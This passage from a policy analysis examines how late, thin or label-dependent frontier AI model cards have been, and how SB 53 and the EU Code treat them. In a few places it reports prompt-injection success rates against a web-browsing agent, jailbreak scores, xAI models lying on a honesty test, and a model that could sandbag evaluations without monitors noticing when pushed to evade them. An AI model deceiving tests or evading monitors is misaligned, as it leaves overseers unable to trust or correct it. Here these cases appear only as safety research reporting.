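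A publication deadline directly addresses late publishing, but its effect on late testing is less certain. On March 25, Google could have truthfully stated that it was relying on its tests of Gemini 2.0, and that might have satisfied a rule like SB 53. The statement would still have been useful, because customers would have known that the dangerous-capability results for the new model were pending, and reporters could have asked about those results rather than where the card was.

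### Deep research and Grok 4

OpenAI's delay is the more defensible of the other two. *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the launch of an agent, built on an early version of the unreleased o3 model, that searches the web and writes long reports. At first only subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan could use it, for up to 100 queries a month. The next day OpenAI added a note saying it had tested the system, rated it "Medium" risk, and would publish a card when it extended access to the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on February 25.

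OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that the company completed its main safety tests, including a final round of dangerous-capability evaluations, before the Pro launch. It used the weeks before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing. If that account is accurate, only the publication was late. OpenAI also kept the promise it had made on the second day, unlike Google, which did not deliver what it had called "forthcoming".

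Pro users nevertheless went without information they could have used. An agent that reads web pages may obey instructions an attacker has planted there, which is known as prompt injection. According to the card, these attacks worked in 1.5% to 4% of text trials and 5% to 19% of trials involving images before OpenAI added protections. Afterwards nearly all of them failed, but OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than those in its test set. In the launch post, OpenAI had cautioned users about made-up facts, unreliable sources and misplaced confidence, but not about planted instructions. For 23 days, somebody using deep research to choose a product had no warning from OpenAI that a web page might be steering the recommendation.

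The evidence for the "Medium" rating also mattered more than the short note implied, because Medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model. OpenAI told the public that deep research was at this limit, then took three weeks to show why the model didn't exceed it.

xAI gave outsiders much less to go on. It presented Grok 4 on July 9 in an hour-long event at which Elon Musk rated the model "better than Ph.D. level". The day before, the company's chatbot had posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler", which nobody brought up on stage, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who called the release "reckless". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* carried a similar complaint from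 Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who said that xAI had published no information about dangerous-capability tests of any kind. Both critics work for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but their factual claim was easy to check, and it was right.

The Grok 4 card, which followed six weeks later, was xAI's first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Until then, the public couldn't have told whether xAI had tested the model thoroughly or barely at all. Google and OpenAI had at least stated that tests had taken place, so outsiders could hold them to that claim. A careless company has a reason to say nothing, because it then can't be caught in a false statement.

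### The companies' reasons for waiting

Google's defence was that the model was "experimental", and so unfinished. That would be a fair reason to delay the card for a trial with a few hundred testers, but it doesn't fit well with a model that anyone could use for free. It also implies that the model would change before the card came out, and the model didn't change. Google ran the benchmarks in its April "Preview" card on the experimental version from March 25, and when it revised the card in May, it changed the model's name from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)".

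OpenAI had already shown that an early release can come with a card when it published its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) in February with what it called a research preview. This was two days after it published the overdue card for deep research. Some experimental models never become products, so a rule that ties the card to the finished product would never require one for them. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own index, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, only a footnote describing it as an experimental release. The defence shouldn't work in California now, since SB 53 covers previews.

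Google said it would publish a full technical report once per model family, after general availability. That is sensible for small revisions, because readers would learn little from seventeen new pages every six weeks. When Google released the May version, it repeated some of the hacking tests, found roughly the same performance, and carried over the other results from March.

But carrying results over only helps readers who have seen the originals. By late June, when Google published the technical report, the public had used at least three versions of the model. Google was roughly on time by its own standard, because its post announcing a later preview still put general availability "a couple of weeks" away. Nolan's description of the report as coming months after the full version therefore seems too harsh, though users had waited about 90 days. Bankston also warned that a version retrained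 for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from, and that a single report on the model family might never cover it.

The case for delay is stronger when the tests are done but nobody has written them up. Safety teams are small, and the people who write the card are often the people running the tests. A launch-day deadline could make them rush the evaluations or drop a useful experiment to finish the card. For that reason, some close observers would rather allow a month's grace, particularly if they think the bigger danger is a company's internal use of a model, which isn't tied to the launch date.

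Rushed cards can contain mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated August 12, and five days later xAI corrected four sets of results, including those for self-harm and for MASK, the lying test on which one of the limits in its framework is based. On balance, the example still favours prompt publication, because readers had the card early and could see from a dated list what had changed.

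A company that has properly tested its model also has some of the results written up already. At Google, an internal council reviewed test data before approving the release, so someone had already summarized that data for senior staff. A company with such a summary could publish a shortened version on launch day, mark it as preliminary and add the rest later. If a company has no such summary, something other than the time needed to write up results is delaying its report.

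Critics reply to all three reasons that people bear the risk from the first day, whatever the company calls the release. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would accept rushing a car or a plane to market and looking into its safety later. The comparison is imperfect, since a card doesn't make a model any safer, and a company can switch off a model on its own servers far more easily than it can recall a car. But it also understates the problem in one way, because drivers choose to get into a car, while patients never agreed to the risk that a hacker would use a new model to break into their hospital. A card won't protect those patients, but the people who defend such networks, who waited 34 days for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, could use early notice that a widely available model has become better at hacking.

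### How long developers spend on testing

Critics suspect that competition is also reducing the testing itself. Wachter told Fortune that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. A trend is hard to confirm without the start and end dates of tests for several generations of models.

The available evidence is a few individual cases. For example, outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and some companies' own staff had hours or days to consider results. These periods are short, but they don't show that earlier ones were longer.

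Developers can also fit testing into a tight schedule by starting before the model is finished. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on what it called a "similar earlier version", and the outside testers also tested an earlier version. Google then checked that the final model had gained no material new ability, and ran limited extra tests in those four areas as a precaution. This is probably better than what it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the evidence was ready when Google had to decide, although it described a slightly different model. How much that difference matters depends on what changed in the last weeks of training, and readers have to rely on Google's statement that little did.

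### Are cards on time now?

The record improved during 2025. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day it launched the product. xAI had a card for Grok 4.1 within a short time of release. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is dated November 17 and describes the model as publicly available. SB 53 has since made the promise to publish a legal duty in California.

However, it would be premature to call same-day publication normal. Anthropic says it publishes a card with every release, but Google's record is hard to check. Google's index lists cards for more than a dozen Gemini models updated in 2026, including Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, but doesn't say when each model launched or when its first card was published. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro reads "Updated 27 June 2025", although Google released the model in March and published a card in April. If a 2026 card had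 come three weeks late, the index wouldn't show that either.

xAI's later cards are easier to date, because the company has begun to print the original date next to the revision. Even then an outsider has to find the launch date elsewhere and decide which launch counts. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, has April 7, 2026 on its front page, which tells a reader when xAI finished the document but not how long people had already been using the model.

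Developers can also publish on time by writing less. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, last updated in August 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and for more about the model's limitations. The earlier card is dated July 21, about three weeks before, so this may be a reasonable way to avoid repetition. However, readers who want to know the new model's limitations have to start with a description of the old one.

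## Which models may go without a full report?

A deadline applies only when a developer owes a report, which can depend on the model's label. In most cases the developer chose that label. Google's "experimental" label delayed the Gemini 2.5 Pro card by three weeks. Other labels have let developers skip the card or use tests of an old model to answer questions about a new one.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

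On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API, which lets other companies build products on its models. AI News' *Tests Suggest OpenAI’s GPT-4.1 Is Less Aligned Than GPT-4o* reports that OpenAI published no system card, saying the model wasn't "frontier".

The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* make that hard to judge. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software problems, AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

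| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |

GPT-4.1 was the best of the five at repairing software but well behind o1 and o3-mini at mathematics and science. Whether that makes it a frontier model depends on which abilities count, and someone worried about cyberattacks would care more about software repair than mathematics. OpenAI also promoted GPT-4.1 for building agents. The company announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API three months later because GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks for less money. GPT-4.5 had a system card from the day of its release, so customers who followed OpenAI's advice moved from a model with a safety report to one without.

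When CyberScoop asked about this for *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 post and its Preparedness Framework. The post limited OpenAI's commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", the same wording as the White House pledge. The framework covers any release that has a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" and whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't already address. But OpenAI dated that version of the framework April 15, the day after it released GPT-4.1, and its card for o3 and o4-mini describes their launch as the first under the new version. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment to test them.

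The o3 card also contains the best argument for OpenAI's decision. That same week, OpenAI ran its full dangerous-capability tests on o3 and o4-mini and found that neither reached the High threshold in any category. If a company's strongest models fall short of a dangerous level, a weaker one probably does too. OpenAI could have made this argument for GPT-4.1 on one page, with the supporting scores.

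Without a card, customers had to rely on outside testers. SplxAI, a company that sells security testing, set up a chatbot as a financial adviser with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated conversations. GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic or allow deliberate misuse. The finding is limited because SplxAI had written the original instructions for GPT-4o, and it got better results after spending four or five hours writing new ones for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had advised customers to write more explicit instructions for the new model, but SplxAI found that adding OpenAI's recommendations to the old instructions didn't solve the problem. Many businesses would probably have reused their existing instructions.

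On May 14, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and made GPT-4.1 mini the default for all users. The same day, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with safety scores for its models. VentureBeat reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests and 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). It scored only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and GPT-4o mini. The StrongReject score could have helped businesses that were choosing a model in April, before the hub opened.

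The hub still fell far short of a system card. OpenAI described its contents as "a subset" of its safety results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. VentureBeat and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) relayed scores for factual accuracy, refusals, jailbreaks and following instructions. None of these scores measures help with weapons or hacking, where the software scores had raised a question. GPT-4.1 stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026. It remained available in the API after that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

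### Gemini Deep Think in February 2026

Deep Think is a setting in which Google's Gemini uses extra computation before answering. Google DeepMind published a separate card for an earlier version, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

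Google's framework at the time called for new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. As Gallagher recounts, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run additional safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. The public could not check how Google had measured the danger. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) had meanwhile described the methods used to benchmark the model's reasoning, and noted that the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 had verified its score on that test.

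A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. A later Google card lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, with no mention of Deep Think, so the newer model alone accounts for 46 of the 53.5 points by which Deep Think beat Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also describes a full dangerous-capability evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode".

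Google's decision looks weak under either account. If Gallagher is right, Google used an old model's results to vouch for a new one. If the spokesperson's first answer was accurate, extra computation more than doubled a reasoning score without changing the underlying model, which seems a good reason to test again.

The results in the 3.1 Pro card were mostly reassuring, and the model reached none of Google's critical levels. On a set of AI research tasks scored against human performance, it averaged 1.27 with Deep Think on, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, it cut a program's running time to 47 seconds, compared with 94 for the human solution. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of awareness of its own situation that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was stronger at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but Deep Think didn't help, and the model did considerably worse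 with it on once Google accounted for the cost of the extra computation.

Nobody could have predicted that pattern from the ARC-AGI-2 score. A large jump in general reasoning may leave hacking ability unchanged while raising the ability to do AI research, so a developer has to test for each danger separately. Google gave no dates for the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it had these results on February 12.

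### Cards that lean on older cards

Three months later, Google openly argued for reusing tests. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), the card for a faster and cheaper model, Google DeepMind wrote that its most generally capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached no critical level. It said Gemini 3.5 Flash had no "material increases in performance with respect to Frontier Safety", so it was confident that the new model wouldn't reach one either. Earlier Gemini 3 models had passed the alert threshold for hacking, so Google ran new tests in that area anyway and found that Gemini 3.5 Flash was below the critical level.

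This is much better than silence, because readers can dispute it. Gemini 3.5 Flash does trail Gemini 3.1 Pro in abstract reasoning, with 72.1% on ARC-AGI-2 against 77.1%. But it beats the older model on every coding and agent benchmark for which the card lists both scores, including 76.2% against 70.3% at working in a computer terminal and 83.6% against 78.2% at multi-step jobs with software tools. Those skills matter for automating AI research, which is one of the dangers Google tracks, and the card contains no new result for that danger. Google may well be right that the model is safe, but it hasn't shown why better coding and tool use leave the danger unchanged.

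The references can also be tiresome to follow. For the risks of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, and the measures against them, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. For known limitations, they have to go to the Gemini 3 Flash card.

xAI used a label to set aside a limit instead of a report. It did publish a card for Grok Code Fast 1, the coding model whose 71.9% on the MASK lying test broke the company's 50% limit. In xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company reasoned that it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general-purpose assistant, so the result raised no serious concern. But it also wrote that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave this as its reason for running most of Grok 4's tests on it. xAI thus treated the model as general-purpose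 when choosing the tests and as a coding tool when reading the results.

AI Lab Watch thinks MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment, so the breach may have endangered nobody. If so, xAI's rule was a poor one, and xAI could have replaced it before the release. Gallagher points out that the coding label is arguably a reason for more scrutiny, because an agent that edits files and runs programs has more opportunities to escape control than a chatbot.

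### When old tests are good enough

There is a serious case for exemptions. OpenAI noted in its framework that it could release better models more often than ever. Some of the most informative tests, such as studies in a biology laboratory, are slow and expensive. If one such study took six weeks, a company that repeated it for each of 12 model updates a year would need 72 weeks of laboratory work annually. It would have to delay updates, including those that fix safety problems, or replace the study with a quicker but worse test. Readers might gain as little from the repeated studies as they did from Google's repeated hacking tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

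Developers also don't need to gather all the safety evidence afresh for a weaker model. If the largest model in a family can't help a novice make a pathogen, a smaller one trained on the same data is unlikely to. OpenAI applies this reasoning when it fine-tunes or compresses a model that stayed below the High threshold, or distils it (trains a smaller model to imitate it). The resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have increased significantly.

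The argument is weaker for behaviour than for ability, because a less capable model can still behave worse. Grok Code Fast 1 did worse than Grok 4 on every test xAI ran of skills useful for weapons or hacking, yet it lied more often. xAI suspected that the cause was its own safety training, which had taught the model to answer any question that had no clear harmful purpose. Fine-tuning can have side effects too. AI News reports that independent researchers' findings suggest GPT-4.1 became less safe than GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code.

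Computation at run time can matter as much as training. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, xAI's later model Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47% on MASK when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't. It met xAI's limit only when it reasoned, so a developer can't assume that a model is safer when it uses less computation.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and prompts. If OpenAI underestimated o3, its results for o3 would be a poor upper bound on what GPT-4.1 can do.

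Small changes also add up. If each of five updates raises a score by 5%, the final version scores about 28% higher than the original (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). A developer that reuses old results should therefore compare the new model with the last one it fully tested, rather than the last one it released.

### Four ways to decide

The table shows how four possible triggers would have applied to GPT-4.1 and the February 2026 Deep Think if each had been in force at the time.

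| Trigger | GPT-4.1 | Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Unknown, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the total | Unknown, because Google hasn't disclosed the total |
| New or "substantially modified" frontier model | Report due if the model passed 10^26 | Report due if it passed 10^26 and ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro; arguable if it ran on Gemini 3 Pro |
| Not "similarly safe or safer" than an assessed model | Report due if compared with GPT-4o; perhaps exempt if compared with o3 | Report probably due, though hacking might qualify for an exemption |
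| Measured gain in capability | Quick tests due, especially for hacking | New tests due, whichever model it ran on |

**Computing power.** The California and New York laws set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which has the advantage of being a number that developers can't dispute. California's total also includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications after the first training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

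The count leaves out the computation a model uses to answer questions, so a developer could increase that computation a hundredfold without changing the total. Outsiders also can't apply the threshold unless the developer publishes its figure. The GPT-4.1 launch post and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card don't include one, so nobody outside the two companies can say for certain whether these models qualify.

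California's SB 53 also covers "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as a new model, so only its computing total would be in doubt. Deep Think is a harder case because, if it ran on an unchanged Gemini 3 Pro, Google could argue that it had modified nothing and had only given the model longer to think. A court might answer that users received something that behaved very differently. The law was already in force that February, so the question mattered if the model exceeded the computing threshold.

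SB 53 lets the largest developers decide in their safety frameworks when a model counts as "substantially modified", but the framework OpenAI uses for California contains no separate test for this. It lists changes that would lead OpenAI to update a European Model Report, such as further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, or new connections to OpenAI's systems that materially increase the risk. This list would make a reasonable definition for California too, but OpenAI applies it only to models covered by the EU's AI Act.

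The EU Code of Practice reduces the reporting duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment and had its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well enough to make the comparison. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the two models must have comparable benchmark scores and similar features, such as architecture. A model that passes doesn't need outside evaluators or a public summary.

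A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the idea with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the large, medium and small versions of Anthropic's Claude. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and puts similar safeguards on the other two, it needs to show little more about them. This is the most careful form of the argument for exemptions, because the developer must compare the exempt model with a specific one, which usually must have been properly assessed.

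Deep Think would have struggled to qualify with Gemini 3 Pro as its reference model, given the gap in reasoning. But the Code's test applies to one risk at a time, and Google's later finding that Deep Think added nothing to hacking ability might have supported a partial exemption. The rule also has a weakness, because GPT-4.1 meets the date condition for a reference model, having been released before July 2025, even though it never had a system card. OpenAI would still have to satisfy the other conditions, but the Code doesn't require the company to have published or sent anyone a report on GPT-4.1.

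A rule could exempt models from a full report based on their measured capability. OpenAI and Google both use a version of this rule in their own frameworks. It comes closest to what people worry about, and it would have flagged GPT-4.1's gain in software skill and Deep Think's in reasoning. But the rule is circular, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether testing is required.

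OpenAI begins with quick automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. If a score is high enough, its Safety Advisory Group can order slower evaluations by experts. This approach would have suited GPT-4.1, since OpenAI could have run the quick tests, published the scores and explained why it stopped there. But the Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers an ambiguous model, so a developer can still avoid the tests by classifying a model as outside the framework. A law based on this approach would need to require the quick tests for every release and have someone other than the developer set the scores that trigger a full report.

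The computing threshold could still determine which developers must run the quick tests, but it is a poor guide to which of their models need a full report.

### Open-weight and Chinese developers

The computing threshold applies to open and closed models alike, and California counts letting people copy a model as deploying it. But a developer that trains more efficiently, or distils a larger model, might match a frontier model's abilities while staying below 10^26 operations. The count that Orrick describes doesn't clearly include the computation used to train the larger model. A Chinese company with no office or assets in the United States could also ignore the rule at little risk, and if it kept its training total secret, California would have trouble proving that a report was due.

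The modification rule works poorly for open-weight models, because the people who modify a model may not be the ones who made it. A startup that downloaded a frontier model and fine-tuned it to drop its refusals would have changed it substantially, but it probably wouldn't become a "frontier developer", since somebody else did nearly all of the training. The original developer wouldn't owe a new report either, because it changed nothing. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by treating the release of weights as a significant change that can require new tests, and by calling for testers to fine-tune the model themselves if its weights will be public.

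Europe's similarity test favours companies with a family of assessed models. A newcomer has no reference model of its own and usually can't see enough of a rival's to make the comparison. The drafters didn't expect many newcomers to need one, because they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An open-weight developer also can't easily claim that its safeguards match those of a hosted model, because anyone with the weights can try to remove them, and the Code lists this vulnerability as a source of risk.

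A capability rule would treat these developers most evenly, because the amount of computation and the country of origin don't affect the result. It would also be the easiest to apply to open models. A government institute or a university could download the weights, run the quick tests and announce that the model needed a full report, without waiting for the developer to choose a label. No rule could force a developer beyond the regulator's reach to write that report, but the testers could publish their own results.

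## Do published cards contain enough to test a safety claim?

Even a card that covers the right model and is published on launch day can contain too little information for readers to check the company's conclusions. Several groups have compared how much developers publish, but each measured something different.

### Counting what developers report

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what seven developers had each published about one leading model. For each kind of danger, the institute noted whether the developer had reported any tests, how detailed the report was, and whether it included numbers and something to compare them with. The table gives the institute's ratings of detail. The last column covers attempts to deceive overseers and other misaligned behaviour.

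| Model | Length in pages | Pages on dangerous capabilities | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 122 | 36 | High | High | High | High |
| OpenAI's o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | Minimal | Minimal | None | None |
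| DeepSeek's R1 | 22 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Zhipu's GLM-4 | 12.5 | None | None | None | None | None |
| xAI's Grok 3 | No card found | None | None | None | None | None |

Three companies reported numbers, Meta described tests without giving results, and the other three had reported no tests of this kind. The ratings are less useful for telling the top three apart. "High" means that Google described its hacking tests in detail, not that the tests were hard enough or that Google drew the right conclusion from them. The table also covers only one model per company at one time, before SB 53 required anything, and xAI has published several cards since.

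Page count was a poor measure of how much a company disclosed about safety. DeepSeek's technical report was five pages longer than Google's card but contained no safety evaluations. Google's card was about a seventh as long as Anthropic's, yet the institute rated both as highly detailed on hacking, AI research and scheming. Dangerous capabilities took up about half of OpenAI's card, 30% of Anthropic's and 7% of Meta's. Two of the cards also covered a second model, and some companies put material in other documents, such as Google's 45-page paper with further results and Anthropic's 25-page report on its safeguards.

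Cards have since become much longer. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, which would take about 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest on average.

Campsie and colleagues wanted to fit the most useful parts of each release onto something the size of a trading card, so they looked for facts that readers could compare, and found relatively few. Companies often run different tests, and when two companies report the same benchmark, they may have used different tools, a different subset of tasks or a different amount of reasoning. The best models now score close to full marks on several older tests, so small differences in their scores mean little. Longer system cards don't solve these problems and can make them worse,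 because readers have to find the sentence about tools or subsets before they know whether two scores are comparable. Campsie and colleagues did not try to verify the companies' results, so their work is better evidence of how hard system cards are to compare than of how far to trust any one card.

A score also needs a threshold to be compared with, and companies set their thresholds in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Although the criteria may be harsh for a young industry, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

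The most worrying result for readers of cards is that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is willing to accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Even if a company with such a threshold published every score it has, outsiders couldn't show that the model had crossed it.

The scoring covers companies' written promises, not their cards or conduct. A company may test more or less carefully than its framework requires. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. But they published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can point to any score it disputes.

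### One hacking claim in four cards

Hacking is probably the easiest danger to report clearly. Developers often test for it with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model either succeeds or fails, so hacking is a good case for tracing a company's claim from test to conclusion.

Meta's card for Llama 4, from April 2025, gave outsiders the least information. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model's ability "to automate cyberattacks, identify and exploit security vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows". Meta gave no scores or further details. For chemical, biological and other weapons, experts had designed evaluations and tried to make the model misbehave, but Meta didn't report their findings in any form that a reader could check.

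Llama 4 was easier for outsiders to test than its rivals in one respect, because Meta let people download it. Anyone with enough computing power could run their own hacking tests. Those tests would show what the model could do, but not what Meta knew when it released the weights, which it could not recall afterward.

Anthropic reported far more about Claude Opus 4. It tested the model on 58 challenges in five areas, including attacks on websites and on encryption. It also used 39 challenges from the benchmark Cybench and three simulated networks. A reader could see where the model was strong and weak. But Anthropic tracked hacking ability without setting a formal threshold for it, so no score would have counted as a failure.

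OpenAI had a threshold, called High, and tested o3 on 100 challenges at high-school, college and professional level and on two complete attacks against a simulated network. The institute recorded comparisons with other models but none with people. An outsider could therefore follow much of the argument that o3 fell short of the High threshold, but would have to guess how a skilled human would have done on the same tasks.

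Google gave the most complete argument of the four in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. Its staff studied ten or more of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into seven stages, beginning with reconnaissance. They asked one or two specialists per attack what each stage had cost, and estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The hacking challenges were meant to indicate how much cheaper the model would make such an attack. The model solved 11 of the 12 older challenges and none of the 13 newer ones, and Google judged that this put it past the alert threshold but below the critical level.

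An outsider can check much of this, since the scores are public and Google stated that they had crossed its own warning threshold. The step from 11 out of 12 to "not reached" is harder to check. Google defines the critical level as enough help with major attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", and no number of solved challenges corresponds to that phrase. Someone has to estimate how much money the model would save an attacker, then decide how large a saving is too large. Google may have judged both well, but a reader who thought 11 out of 12 looked dangerous couldn't prove it from the score.

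Google also retired the other hacking tests it had used in earlier cards because they added little to this one. Retiring stale tests is sensible, but it leaves readers less to compare between models.

In September 2026, OpenAI had to make a different kind of claim, that its safeguards were good enough, because GPT-6 Astra had crossed the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Few people will demand proof when a company admits that its product is dangerous, although a developer may gain something from making its model sound powerful. The claim about safeguards needs checking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was much harder to jailbreak than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and, in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

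A reader of the overview alone can't tell whether those flags fell from 2% of tasks to 1% or from 0.02% to 0.01%. OpenAI directs readers to the full system card for the evidence. That card is about 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' index of cards.

OpenAI also disclosed that when its testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors catching it. A low score shows a lack of ability only if the model performed as well as it could. This result doesn't mean that Astra held back in ordinary tests, and OpenAI found that it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But however many scores OpenAI publishes, outsiders can't tell from them alone whether Astra held back.

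### Why the biological claim is harder to check

Google's claim about weapons in the Gemini 3 Pro report draws on more kinds of evidence but fewer numbers than its hacking claim. Google concluded that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not enough new or complete detail to be much help to an attacker with low to medium resources. Its evidence included multiple-choice tests, open-ended questions, and exercises in which experts tried to get more help from the model than they could find on the web. Outside testers, whom Google didn't name in that section, reached similar conclusions.

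Readers could compare scores on the multiple-choice tests with those of earlier models, though Google cautioned that the knowledge these tests measure is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. For the open-ended questions and expert exercises, Google described its conclusions in words, such as "minimal uplift". Two experts could read the same transcripts and disagree about whether the help was minimal, and a reader who has seen neither the transcripts nor a tally cannot judge which expert is right.

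Laboratory work would be better evidence, because a model's advice may fail once a novice has to handle real equipment. Google cited early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet. Google gave no figures from the trial, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Gemini 3 Pro.

Google had also moved the threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had set off the alert for these weapons, and at first the company couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA and showed no significant change on troubleshooting virology experiments, yet it did not set off the alert. Google explained that it had updated its framework, which was now "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be an improvement,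 but readers can't tell how much of the difference between the two results came from the models and how much from the new threshold.

The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold biology questions and answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold how often the experts extracted something useful or what rate would have been too high. Proposed standards for minimum contents call for figures of this kind.

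### What METR read that the public could not

An outside group has compared Anthropic's public evidence with its private evidence. The company's second Risk Report, published on August 14, 2026, is 186 pages long, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, so a critic can dispute one while accepting the rest. Anthropic openly limits some of these claims. For example, it claims only that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment was "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

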